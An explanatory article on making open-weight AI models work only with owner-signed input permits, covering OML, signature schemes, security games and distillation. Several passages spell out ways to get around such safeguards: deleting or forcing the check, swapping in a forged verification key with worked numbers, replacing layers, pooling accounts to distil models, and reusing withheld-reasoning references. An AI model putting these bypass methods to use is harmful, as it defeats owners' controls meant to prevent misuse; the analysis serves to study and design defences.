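# Making AI model weights useless without a signed input: access-control designs for open models

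## What does it mean to release a model that needs a signed input?

A large language model is a program that computes its answers from billions of learned numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, usually at great expense. Running the finished model, called inference, combines the weights with a numerical form of the user's prompt to produce an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run inference without permission. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples to change its behaviour.

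Developers mostly let other people use a model in one of two ways. Some keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. Some researchers now propose a middle option, in which anyone may download and run the model, but it gives useful answers only when the owner has cryptographically signed the input. The owner's signature on one particular input is called a permit. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), short for "open-access, monetizable, and loyal", gives the fullest account of the idea.

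### API or open weights

An API lets a model's owner check who its customers are, filter prompts and answers, watch for misuse, charge for every query and withdraw a model that turns out badly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found its April 2025 update excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. However, the owner loses customers who cannot send their data outside their own systems, which Cheng and colleagues say include hospitals, financial firms and government agencies.

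Customers have to take a lot on trust. Anthropic's Fable 5 provided several examples within a week of its release in June 2026. Its 319-page safety documentation disclosed that some requests about advanced AI development would silently go to a weaker model. After researchers protested, the company promised to make every such switch visible, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users…*. Then the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and the company switched the model off for every customer the same day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also mentions that the company keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to study attacks on its safeguards. The model stayed unavailable for three weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under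 threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. There may have been good reasons for each of these decisions, but customers had no say in them.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can keep their prompts private, adapt the model as they like, and count on it not to change or disappear overnight. But the developer loses most means of control, as Casper and colleagues explain, because users can switch off any filter that comes with the model, train the model to stop refusing requests, and keep using and sharing copies even if the developer regrets the release. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but it has no way to withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

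The owner's income suffers too, because any cloud company can rent out the same model. In July 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (the word fragments used to measure text) for its v4 flash model. The cheapest outside provider, Hindustan Times reported, charged $0.18, and it had no training costs to recover. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, open-weight models handled nearly a third of tokens by late 2025, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. But closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models there between May and September of that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings*.

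Users of open weights are responsible for their own hardware, security and updates, and the hardware requirements can be large. The files of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, come to about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware gives requirements that range from eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips to 64 or more accelerators. Users who want to run a model of that size themselves need their own data centre, whether or not the model requires a permit.

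### Hashes, signatures and permits

A digital signature is computed from a hash of the text being signed. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short number. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its SHA-256 hash except by guessing texts and hashing each guess. Nor does anyone know a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the text when it is signed.

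Signing takes a pair of keys. The owner keeps the signing key secret and uses it to turn a hash into a signature. Anybody can then use the public verification key to check that the signature and the hash belong together. RSA, one of the oldest such schemes, shows how this is possible, and very small numbers will do for the purpose. (Real RSA prepares the hash in a more elaborate way and works with numbers of more than 600 digits.)

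The owner multiplies two secret primes, say 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, and an exponent, 3, as the verification key. The owner also uses the primes to calculate a secret exponent, 7, chosen so that 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. To sign a hash of 4, the owner computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by computing 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original hash. In this example, it is easy to factor 33 into 3 and 11 and find the secret exponent. But nobody knows how to factor a product of two primes with hundreds of digits each in any reasonable time on today's computers. That difficulty protects against forgery, which means making a valid permit without the signing key.

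A password is much cruder than a signature because one secret unlocks the model for every prompt. If it leaks, anyone who has it can use the model, whereas a leaked permit releases only the answer to one prompt. A message authentication code (MAC) is closer to a signature because it also belongs to one particular message, but the same secret key both creates and checks it. This suits two banks that trust each other. A downloadable model, however, would have to include that key, and any user who extracted it could issue permits. With signatures, the download contains only the verification key, which doesn't help anyone sign.

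Signed inputs are also easy to confuse with signed models, which already exist. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes software that hashes a model's files, with SHA-256 for example, and signs the resulting list so that users can check that the files are genuine. Google (2025) hopes to extend the practice to datasets. Users have good reason to check a model's signature, because it protects them against a tampered download. A signed input instead protects the model's owner against unapproved use, and the software that checks it runs on the computer of the person it is meant to restrain.

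### One query, step by step

Cheng and colleagues write x for the prompt, h(x) for its hash and p for the permit. With the toy numbers from above, a single query in their ideal scheme goes as follows.

1. The user writes a prompt and hashes it on their own machine. Suppose that the hash is 4.
2. The user sends the hash to the owner, along with whatever else the owner requires, such as a payment or proof of identity.
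3. The owner decides whether to allow the query. If so, the owner signs the hash with the signing key and sends back the permit, 16.
4. The user gives the model both the prompt and the permit.
5. The gate, which is the part of the download that checks permits, hashes the prompt afresh and tests the permit against the result with the verification key.

In this case 16³ leaves a remainder of 4, the two hashes agree, and the model gives the same answer as the original model, or one very close to it. If the user has no permit or makes up a number, the test fails and the output should be worthless, such as an error message or noise. The test also fails if the user attaches the permit 16 to a different prompt with a hash of 5, because the permit, though genuine, still yields 4.

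The user runs the inference, and the owner only signs a hash, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation that inference does. Cheng (2025), in slides also titled *OML*, calls making permits the "critical compute", a small calculation that secures the value of a very large one.

Under the basic scheme, each turn of a conversation needs a new permit, because the model's input normally includes the earlier turns and so has a new hash. An owner can therefore cut users off by refusing to sign, even mid-conversation, just as an API provider can. But permits never expire, so a user can run an old prompt again next year or give the prompt and its permit to a friend.

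An owner who receives only a hash of the prompt can count queries and charge for them, but cannot tell whether the prompt asks how to bake a cake or how to make a nerve agent. To judge a query, the owner must either see the prompt, which removes much of the privacy that makes a local model attractive, or rely on knowing who the user is.

### Why a login on a website is easier

Checking a permit in an open model is harder than checking a password on a website because the user controls the computer that does the checking. A website checks passwords on its own server, and visitors have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs. The site can block an account after five wrong guesses, record every attempt and fix a flaw the same day.

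A downloaded model gives its user white-box access, the ability to read, run and change every weight and every step of the computation. The user can pause the gate partway through, inspect it, alter it and try again as many times as needed, with nobody watching. If one attempt succeeds, the owner cannot fix the copies already in circulation.

A strong signature makes permits hard to forge, but it does not force anyone to check them. In the simplest design, a branch in the code runs the model if the permit passes and stops if it fails. Cheng and colleagues themselves point out that an attacker can delete this branch and keep the model. The attacker has then achieved extraction, which means obtaining a model that works as well as the original and needs no permit. To prevent this, a design has to bind the check to the model's useful computation so tightly that nobody can remove the check without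 ruining the computation, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from this requirement.

### Payment and misuse

Some people want such a scheme so they can be paid for models they release openly, and others want it to stop dangerous uses.

Payment matters most to the originators of OML, a group from Princeton, the Sentient Foundation, the University of Washington and the University of Illinois. According to Cheng, the proposal first appeared in September 2024 as a white paper for Sentient, a start-up that combines cryptocurrency technology with AI. A revised version followed in 2025, and a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, accepted it. OML stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. "Open-access" means anyone can obtain the model and run it locally, which Cheng's slides distinguish from "open-weight". "Monetizable" means the owner can charge for each use,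 whereas the seller of ordinary weights can charge only once for the whole file. "Loyal" means the model gives good answers only for uses the owner has approved beforehand. Cheng and colleagues define these aims formally and prove limits on how far any scheme can meet them.

Loyalty is meant for safety, and it sets a much higher standard than payment does. An owner who wants payment can tolerate some theft, as shops do, and pursue the thieves afterwards, but an owner who fears a biological attack cannot, because one extracted copy on a public website would make the model available to everyone. In the words of Cheng's slides, "harm cannot be monetized". Yet OML 1.0, the version the group has built, gives up advance control. It relies on fingerprints, which are secret questions and answers trained into the model, so that the owner can later catch companies that run the model without paying.

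Fear of misuse is most common among safety researchers and the developers of closed models. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing models whose ordinary abilities are open to everyone, while sensitive ones, such as advanced virology, are restricted to authorised users. The secret key rearranges some of the weights and works for every prompt, so it controls access by user rather than by query.

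*Policy-based Access to Powerful Models*, an undated project proposal by the cryptographer Pratyush Ranjan Tiwari, describes something closer to a permit. The user must sign every query, and the mathematics of the scheme allows signatures only on queries that satisfy a safety policy set by an authority. The model runs in isolated hardware. Tiwari started from a finding that $200 of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training.

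Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models are very difficult to guard or monitor and that nobody can withdraw them after release, but he also called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He proposed mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and did not endorse requiring signed inputs.

The worry has become more concrete as open models have improved. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* included a report that GLM 5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for six releases and at roughly $1,000 each. Such attacks are a reason to control access, but one owner can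 achieve only so much because signed inputs restrain the users of only one model. Someone who cannot get a permit can wait a few months for a model of similar ability that doesn't require one.

### Where the gate can sit

The designs differ above all in where they put the gate. It can sit:

- beside the model, as ordinary code that checks the permit before inference begins;
- in the model's trained behaviour, if the network has learned to answer well only when the right credential appears in its input;
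- in the arrangement of the weights, some of which a secret key must move into different positions before the restricted abilities appear;
- in an obfuscated or encrypted program, where the user cannot find the check or cannot read the answer without the owner's help;
- in a chip that hides the weights from the owner of the machine and runs them only after checking the permit itself.

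## What must such a scheme guarantee, and what can no scheme prevent?

Cheng and colleagues set four conditions a working scheme must meet and define two games an attacker must not be able to win. They also prove that an attacker who buys enough permits can still copy the model.

### Four conditions

Write M for the original model and M_oml for the released version, which takes a prompt x and a permit p. A function dist(a, b) measures how far apart two answers are, and the owner chooses it to suit the task. The conditions are:

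1. Authorization: the user sends the hash h(x) to the owner, who may approve it and return the matching permit pₓ.
2. Fidelity: dist(M_oml(x, pₓ), M(x)) ≤ ε_utility. With the right permit, the release answers almost exactly as the original would.
3. Protection: dist(M_oml(x, p), M(x)) > ε_robust for every invalid p, where ε_robust is larger than ε_utility. Without the right permit, the answer is far off.
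4. Overhead: the release needs at most 1 + ε_overhead times as much computation as the original.

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a bank payment is fraudulent, and the distance is the squared difference between two estimates. The owner sets ε_utility at 0.001 and ε_robust at 0.1. For one payment, the original model gives 0.80. With a permit, the release gives 0.79, a distance of 0.0001, which is within the ε_utility limit. Without a permit, it gives 0.30, a distance of 0.25, which is above the ε_robust minimum. An estimate of 0.70 would have a distance of 0.01, which falls between the two thresholds and would be unacceptable with or without a permit. If ε_overhead is 0.05, a query that took two seconds on the original model may take up to 2.1 seconds on the release.

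In practice, protection can only hold for most prompts or on average. Suppose the locked model always returns 0.50. For a payment whose correct answer is 0.55, the squared error is only 0.0025, so the condition fails even though the thief has learned nothing. The gate could instead push every answer well away from the truth, but then the thief could learn from the errors. A model that always gets yes-or-no questions wrong is as useful as one that always gets them right, because its answers can be reversed.

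Distance is hard to define for text because similar wording doesn't always mean similar content. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character, while two good summaries of the same article may not share a sentence. Cheng and colleagues leave the choice of measure open, so the strength of the guarantee depends on the measure chosen.

### Two games

In both games the attacker has white-box access to the release and may obtain up to N permits.

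In the extraction game, the attacker must produce a standalone model that needs no permit. The attacker wins if, on a fresh prompt drawn at random from the usual mix, the copy's answer is within ε_utility of the original's. In the forgery game, the attacker sees a fresh prompt and must produce a permit that makes the release answer it properly. A scheme is secure if no attacker with a given amount of computing time and N permits has more than some small probability of winning either game.

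An unforgeable signature guarantees security only in the forgery game. When the gate is an ordinary branch in the code, the simplest design, the attacker can win that game only with a valid signature on a hash that the owner never signed. A sound signature scheme prevents this however many permits the attacker has already seen. But the attacker can always win the extraction game by deleting the branch, which requires no permits. In their slides, Cheng and colleagues sort attacks into removing the check, tampering with its result and counterfeiting permits. Cryptographic permits are provably secure only against counterfeiting. Cheng and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently strong form of obfuscation would prevent the attacker from winning either game.

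If a free model already agrees with the original on 60% of ordinary prompts, anyone can submit that model and win the extraction game 60% of the time, so the probability of winning can't be "small". A fairer test is how much better the attacker does than someone who never downloaded the release.

The choice of test prompts also matters. A thief who copies only the model's skill at finding software flaws will do badly on prompts asking for recipes and poems, and so lose the game, even though the owner may consider this the worst possible theft.

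### What a permit should cover

Cheng and colleagues tie a permit only to h(x), so what the permit allows depends on what x includes. If x is only the user's latest message, a permit for "Yes, go on" works in every conversation where that message could come next, whether the subject is cake or nerve agents. The hash therefore has to cover the whole conversation so far and the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application places before the user's first message.

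A less obvious way to steer a model is a "prefill", in which the user writes the opening words of the answer and the model continues from there. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the ways to steer a model that APIs commonly offer. Anthropic removed the option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but it is harder to remove on a user's own machine. A language model writes one token at a time and computes each from the prompt and everything written so far, so a user who controls this loop can insert words after the gate has approved the prompt. To prevent this, the protected program has to run the whole loop itself or require a new permit for every token.

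Models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many different answers. Libon and colleagues distinguish the number of queries an attacker can make from the number of distinct prompts they have. A permit that covers only the prompt limits the prompts but not the queries, because the user can run the same prompt a thousand times and keep every answer. The owner can prevent this by also signing the sampling settings and the seed, the number that determines the random choices.

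A fuller permit might therefore be a signed line such as "input hash 2cf24dba…, model version 2, seed 7, at most 1,000 tokens, valid until 31 December". The owner can charge by the length of the answer without seeing the prompt.

If nobody can remove the gate, an offline program can enforce most of that line. It can hash the conversation, compare the version number, set the seed and stop after 1,000 tokens, because these steps need only the input and the permit. It cannot enforce the date or limit the permit to one use. A program started twice from the same state with the same inputs does the same thing, so it cannot distinguish a first run from a second, or December from January.

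Obvious remedies fail for the same reason. If the program reads the computer's clock, the user can set the clock back. If the program records used permits in a file, the user can restore an earlier copy of the file. If the owner's server signs the current time, the user can save the signed message and replay it next year. If the program generates a random number and asks the server to sign it along with the time, the user can return the whole machine to its earlier state and supply the same number again. The scheme needs either a live connection to something the user doesn't control or hardware that the user can't return to an earlier state.

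Reuse matters less when a permit covers only one prompt and seed. Running them again only reproduces an answer the user could have saved, and giving a friend the prompt and permit is no worse than forwarding that answer. The owner may lose a sale, but nobody can use the permit to ask a new question.

Reusing a permit does harm when the permit leaves part of the input unsigned, and owners will be tempted to issue permits like that. An AI agent reads files and web pages as it works through a long task, and each one changes the input, so a single task could need hundreds of permits. Signing only the opening instruction would be more convenient, but a permit for "deal with my email" would then permanently cover anything the user chose to put in the mailbox.

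Something similar has already happened to an API. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Claude withheld its full reasoning from customers and returned a reference, which the API could use to look up the reasoning in later calls. The Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. They didn't have to forge references, because genuine ones also worked outside the conversation they came from. Attackers had achieved a similar result by altering the instructions, tools or messages that precede the reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to block such changes for new API accounts, which it could do because the check runs on its own servers.

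### Copying the model from authorised answers

An attacker can also buy permits like any other customer and train another model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, teaches a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" and doesn't require bypassing the signature check. Signatures can't prevent it, because paying customers must be able to read the answers.

Cheng and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permits. If the number of possible prompts is finite, the attacker can request a permit for each one and record every answer. A model that takes 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient has only 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a table of that size fits on a laptop. A language model has too many possible prompts for such a table, so the attacker collects answers to random prompts and looks for a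 model that fits them. That model's error on new prompts shrinks towards zero as the number of answers grows. Neither attack uses the released weights, so both work equally well against an ordinary API.

Theorem 3 puts a number on the second attack. The attacker collects N authorised answers to random prompts, considers a family of possible models that includes the original, and picks the one that fits best. (It is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows such a family if the download reveals the model's architecture.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the copy's average squared error is at most ε, provided that

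N ≥ C(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here C is a constant and d is the pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexible the family is. It is roughly the largest number of prompts for which the family's answers can fall above or below chosen marks in every combination. For straight lines d is 2, because lines can pass above or below marks at two points in every combination, but not at three.

Cheng and colleagues leave C unspecified and don't calculate d for a real language model, so any worked example rests on guesses. Suppose C is 1 and d is the number of weights in a 70-billion-weight model, though the true d may well be higher. If the permitted error ε is 0.01 and the chance of failure δ is 1%, then log(1/δ) is about 4.6, and N is about 70 billion divided by 0.0001, or 700 trillion answers. The choice of δ hardly matters because 4.6 is tiny next to 70 billion, but halving ε quadruples N.

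According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), which cites Fortune, Claude Fable costs $50 per million output tokens. At that price, a 1,000-token answer costs five cents, and 700 trillion such answers would cost $35 trillion, more than the US economy produces in a year.

This should not reassure an owner, because the theorem gives a number of answers that is enough for copying and does not show that fewer would fail. Cheng and colleagues conclude that owners must keep N below a limit of this form. That is necessary to defeat this particular attack, but it does not guarantee protection against better ones. The figure also depends heavily on the setting. For yes-or-no answers, their appendix gives a different formula, which yields about 32 trillion from the same guesses.

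Real attackers have several advantages that the theorem leaves out. They can choose informative prompts instead of random ones. They can start from a capable open-weight model, or from the locked release itself, and they may want only one skill. The student model can also learn from all of the hundreds or thousands of tokens in each answer.

### How many answers does distillation need?

A few thousand examples can be enough to teach a model a narrow skill. *PassNet* (2026) tested models on writing the parts of a compiler that make AI programs run faster. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce 3,899 successful worked examples, then fine-tuned an open model with 30 billion weights on them. The open model's score rose from 0.139 to 0.371, closing about 86% of the gap to frontier models, which scored 0.410. But Claude had two attempts at each of 4,476 tasks, with up to 50 rounds per attempt, so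 producing the examples could have taken nearly 450,000 permits under a scheme that required one for every round.

Results in mathematics vary more. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a popular test from 14.6% to 45.8%. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a student with three billion weights learned from the written reasoning of commercial models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. When trained on questions and answers without the reasoning, it reached only 3.4%. On MATH, a harder set, training on the reasoning raised its score from 1% to between 12% and 16%, not much better than the 11% it reached without the reasoning. Such low starting scores suggest that the student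 often failed to answer in the expected form, so some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. A real attacker would probably start with an already capable student, as *DistillGuard* (2026) assumes in its tests.

Commercial campaigns have been much larger than these experiments. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. By September, Anthropic had attributed another 151 million to Alibaba for May to July alone. These figures don't show how many exchanges the companies needed, and some of the exchanges served other purposes, such as cleaning data or answering the companies' own customers. Anthropic reports that distillation brought significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but does not say how many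 fewer. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours restrictions on them, so publishing the numbers would help readers judge its claim.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and concluded that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can preserve selected skills in smaller systems (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, The Straits Times). That may be tolerable for an owner who sells a general assistant, but not for one who fears a particular skill. Filtering prompts by subject may not help much, because Anthropic found that distilled models can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges used to train them contain little about those subjects.

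### Limits, prices and users who pool their answers

The owner would naturally respond by rationing permits or charging more for them. Both measures work against a single customer who needs many answers, but neither works well against many customers who share their answers.

In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker with K accounts that each make T queries. The bound on the gap between the student model's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT), so it depends only on the total number of queries. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries per account can make the bound ten times smaller by opening 100 accounts, while each account still looks like an ordinary customer's.

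Real attackers spread their requests this way. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* cites Anthropic's finding that one Alibaba campaign made 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, 2026. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, fewer than many office workers make, so a limit of 50 a day would not have blocked the average account. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), a joint warning from the three US agencies, adds that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers and switched providers when one blocked them.

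Customers' answers can be pooled without their cooperation. According to Anthropic, some resellers of access to Claude save and sell their users' conversations, and the developer SenseTime trained on conversations it bought this way. The owner of a signed model could therefore verify every customer's identity and still have a middleman collect and sell the model's answers.

API providers have some effective defences against distillation. Anthropic has said that its latest measures cut the data that distillers harvest by 90–99% and may cost it 5–7% of its revenue, though according to Hindustan Times it doesn't promise that this will last. But several of these defences depend on seeing the prompts or controlling the output. For example, Anthropic looks for variations of one prompt that arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. An owner who receives only hashes can't do this,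 because changing one letter of a prompt changes the whole hash. The owner can still check identities and payments, but would have to read the prompts to spot similar ones.

Hiding information is also harder. Many API providers have restricted access to the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, because they help people copy the model. Unless the scheme hides the computation, someone who runs the model locally can read all of these probabilities at every step, and may therefore learn more from one permit than from one API answer.

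The same problem affects defences that make answers less useful for training. Antidistillation sampling, for example, favours tokens that should make a student model worse. Libon and colleagues found that deleting the repetitive passages it tends to produce raised the student's accuracy significantly. A local user could skip the altered sampling and read the original probabilities. Diao and colleagues propose a gentler defence, which gives similar prompts from different accounts the same random choices, so that extra accounts provide fewer new examples. An owner could do this by putting the seed in the permit, but would have to read the prompt to know which others it resembles, and the user could still get the full range of answers from the probabilities.

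The remaining option is to raise the price. At five cents each, 800,000 answers of 1,000 tokens cost $40,000. If the model cost $100 million to train and the owner wants copying to cost as much, each answer would have to cost $125, which hardly any honest customer would pay. Charging only heavy users more doesn't help, since a thousand light users can buy 800 answers each and pool them. A cap on the total number of permits across all customers would stop pooling, but 10,000 customers would use up 800,000 permits after 80 questions each.

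## Why can a signature check added to the model be removed?

In the simplest design, a branch in the code checks the permit p before it runs the model M on the prompt x:

```
function answer(x, p):
    if verify(verification_key, hash(x), p):
        return M(x)
    else:
        return nothing
```

The user can shorten this to:

```
function answer(x):
    return M(x)
```

The shorter version needs no permit and even runs slightly faster.

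An attacker often doesn't need to delete the signature check. Safetensors, a common format for weights, holds a short header and the raw numbers but no code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. The check therefore has to be in a separate program, and the user can load the same numbers into another program that lacks it.

The owner could instead ship one compiled program with the weights inside, which would make the check harder to find. Software crackers have been removing checks from compiled programs since the 1980s. Compiling turns an "if" into a jump instruction, and the usual crack changes that instruction so that the program always takes the same path. Only one person has to do this, because everyone else can download the result.

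### One yes-or-no value

Suppose the owner replaces the branch with arithmetic. The gate computes a number b, which is 1 for a valid permit and 0 for an invalid one, and the program returns

b × M(x) + (1 − b) × noise

The user no longer has an "if" to delete, but can replace b with 1. The same attack works on any gate that reduces the permit to a single yes or no. However complicated the check is, the rest of the program uses only its result, which the user can set by hand.

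A signature check can still be removed if it is built out of weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a shallow neural network can carry out some signature checks, so a gate could look like a few more layers of the model. They were studying how a dishonest developer might hide a secret switch in a classifier, and they did not try to hide it from someone who reads the weights. The owner of a permit scheme has a harder job, because users have to give the check permits and so already know it exists.

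To find b, the user can run one prompt twice, once with a genuine permit and once with a made-up number, and see where the two runs first differ. Running a few other prompts with their own genuine permits would show which of the differing values is the same every time the permit is valid. The same comparison would find every check even if the owner scattered a hundred of them through the program, and software could automate most of it.

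The user can also keep the gate and replace the verification key. In the toy RSA example, the download contains the product 33 and the exponent 3. The user picks the primes 5 and 11, replaces 33 with their product, 55, and calculates the matching secret exponent, 27. For a hash of 4, the user's permit is the remainder when 4²⁷ is divided by 55, which is 49. The gate accepts this permit because dividing 49³ = 117,649 by 55 leaves a remainder of 4. Replacing a real 600-digit key is no harder, and the user can then sign permits for anybody.

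A signature check that is hard to remove by training can still be easy to cut out. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rebuilt, at a similar size, so that gradient descent, the usual method of training and fine-tuning, never changes it. The rebuilt network has enough redundancy that altering any single weight has no effect on its output. Gradient descent measures the effect of a tiny change in each weight, so it leaves every weight as it was. But the proof covers only gradient descent, so it offers no protection against a user who overwrites several weights at once or removes a whole layer.

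### What entanglement would have to achieve

Cheng and colleagues call binding the check to the model's computation "verifier entanglement", and they aim to make removing the check as hard as retraining the model from scratch. In the two main steps of their general procedure, the owner embeds a verifier that returns 0 or 1, then entangles it with the model's critical paths so that valid permits lead to good answers and invalid ones to bad answers.

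A plain wrapper also meets this description of what the finished program should do. A verifier that returns 0 or 1 produces a value that a user can overwrite. Cheng and colleagues suggest placing gates throughout the network, for instance on the numbers that control how strongly each layer contributes to the result. If a model has 80 layers, and each contributes fully with a permit and at one-fifth strength without one, the user can bypass the gates by setting 80 numbers to 1.

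For entanglement to work, the permit would have to supply something that the model needs and the download lacks, such as a key that decrypts some of the weights. Although permits differ from prompt to prompt, the weights stay the same, so every valid permit would have to produce the same decrypted weights. The user could buy one permit, save those weights and never buy another. To prevent this, the permit would have to supply something different for every prompt and useless for any other, and an ordinary neural network doesn't depend on anything like that.

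Networks may also learn to work without a gate, as Yan (2026) found in *SpanKey*. For each query, SpanKey mixes a few secret patterns of numbers in random proportions to make a key, then uses the key to adjust the activations, the values passed between layers. Yan first trained an image classifier using only correct keys. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one version scored between 81.8% and 90.4% whether it received the right key, a wrong key or none at all. Training had taught it to ignore the key, which Yan calls "key absorption".

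To make the key matter, Yan had to train networks to reject wrong keys. A small network for recognising handwritten digits then rejected 99.2% of images when Yan left out the key, so deleting the gate no longer worked. But replacing the final layer and fine-tuning on 50 labelled images raised accuracy to 97.9%, compared with 64.8% for a new network trained on the same images. Accuracy was the same when Yan trained only the new final layer, so the earlier layers must have kept nearly all of their ability to recognise digits.

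Recognizing handwritten digits is an easy task, and 50 examples would probably not be enough for a large language model. Still, the network seemed to depend completely on its key until someone replaced one layer.

### A signature check on an image classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues designed a hidden signature check that lets a dishonest developer change a classifier's answers. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) adapted this check to keep out unapproved users and built a working version for ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier.

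The classifier and the verifier run side by side. For each batch of images, the software turns a small corner of the first image into a message and signs it with a key that the user supplies. The verifier then checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier's output is unchanged. Otherwise the software uses a hash to pick a category and swaps that category's score with the highest one.

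On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.26% with a valid key and 9.91% without one. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, it was 80.11% with a key and 0.09% without. Random guessing would score 10% and 0.1%, so the locked classifier was no better than chance. The swap should have this effect, because the hash picks a category regardless of what the picture shows.

The classifier computes the right answer before the signature check replaces it. On a user's own machine, that answer is in memory during every unapproved query, so the user can print it before it is replaced. Ngo and colleagues note that in a similar design for proving ownership, fine-tuning the classifier can't damage the separate verifier. The same separation lets a user remove the verifier without damaging the classifier. Ngo and colleagues limit their guarantees to black-box access and leave white-box access to future work.

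Even black-box users may be able to work out the right answer without a valid key if they can see all the scores. Suppose the true scores for a picture are cat 70, dog 20, frog 6 and ship 4. One wrong key swaps cat with frog, and another swaps cat with ship. Between the two outputs, the scores for cat, frog and ship change. Of these three, only cat never comes top, so it must be the right answer. Returning only the name of the top category would prevent this.

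The design also differs from a permit scheme because the user supplies a signing key that works for any image, which makes the key more like a password. If the owner signed instead, a signature on one corner of the first image would leave the rest of the batch unsigned, so a user could get approval for a picture of a cake and then add any other images to the batch.

### Scrambling a language model's last step

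*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) puts the gate near the end of a language model. The last main layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and a final layer turns this list into a score for every possible next token. K-OTG adds a hook, a piece of code that runs just before the final layer and scrambles the hidden state unless the request comes with a key.

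The scrambling has three steps, which a list of three numbers is enough to illustrate. Take (3, −1, 2).

1. Reorder the numbers, for example to (2, 3, −1).
2. Flip some of the signs, giving (2, −3, −1).
3. Reflect the list as if in a mirror. A reflection in a direction v subtracts 2(h·v)v from the list h, where h·v multiplies matching entries and adds the results. With v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), this gives (3.44, −1.08, −1).

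K-OTG uses three such reflections. Every step is reversible and preserves the sum of the squares of the numbers, which is 14 in this example. The exact scramble depends on a secret held by the server and a random number that changes with every request.

Khan also trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a model whose own weights stay fixed. Each training example appeared twice, once beginning with a key (an ordinary string of text) and ending with a proper answer, and once with no key and ending with a marker meaning "blocked". General, coding and mathematical requests had separate keys.

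Khan tested the method on two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. Without a key, their perplexities were about 1.25 million and 988,000, respectively. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between. Guessing evenly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000, so the locked Llama model did much worse than guessing. This makes sense because it was trained to predict the "blocked" marker instead of ordinary text. In normal use, the software returns the marker without generating an answer, so the scores of zero that Khan reports for other unapproved tasks are weak evidence of how well the scrambling works.

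With the right key, between 91% and 96% of prompts produced a suitable answer. With a key for a different kind of request, at most 10% did. The test covered an honest customer using the wrong key, but not an attacker who edits the program.

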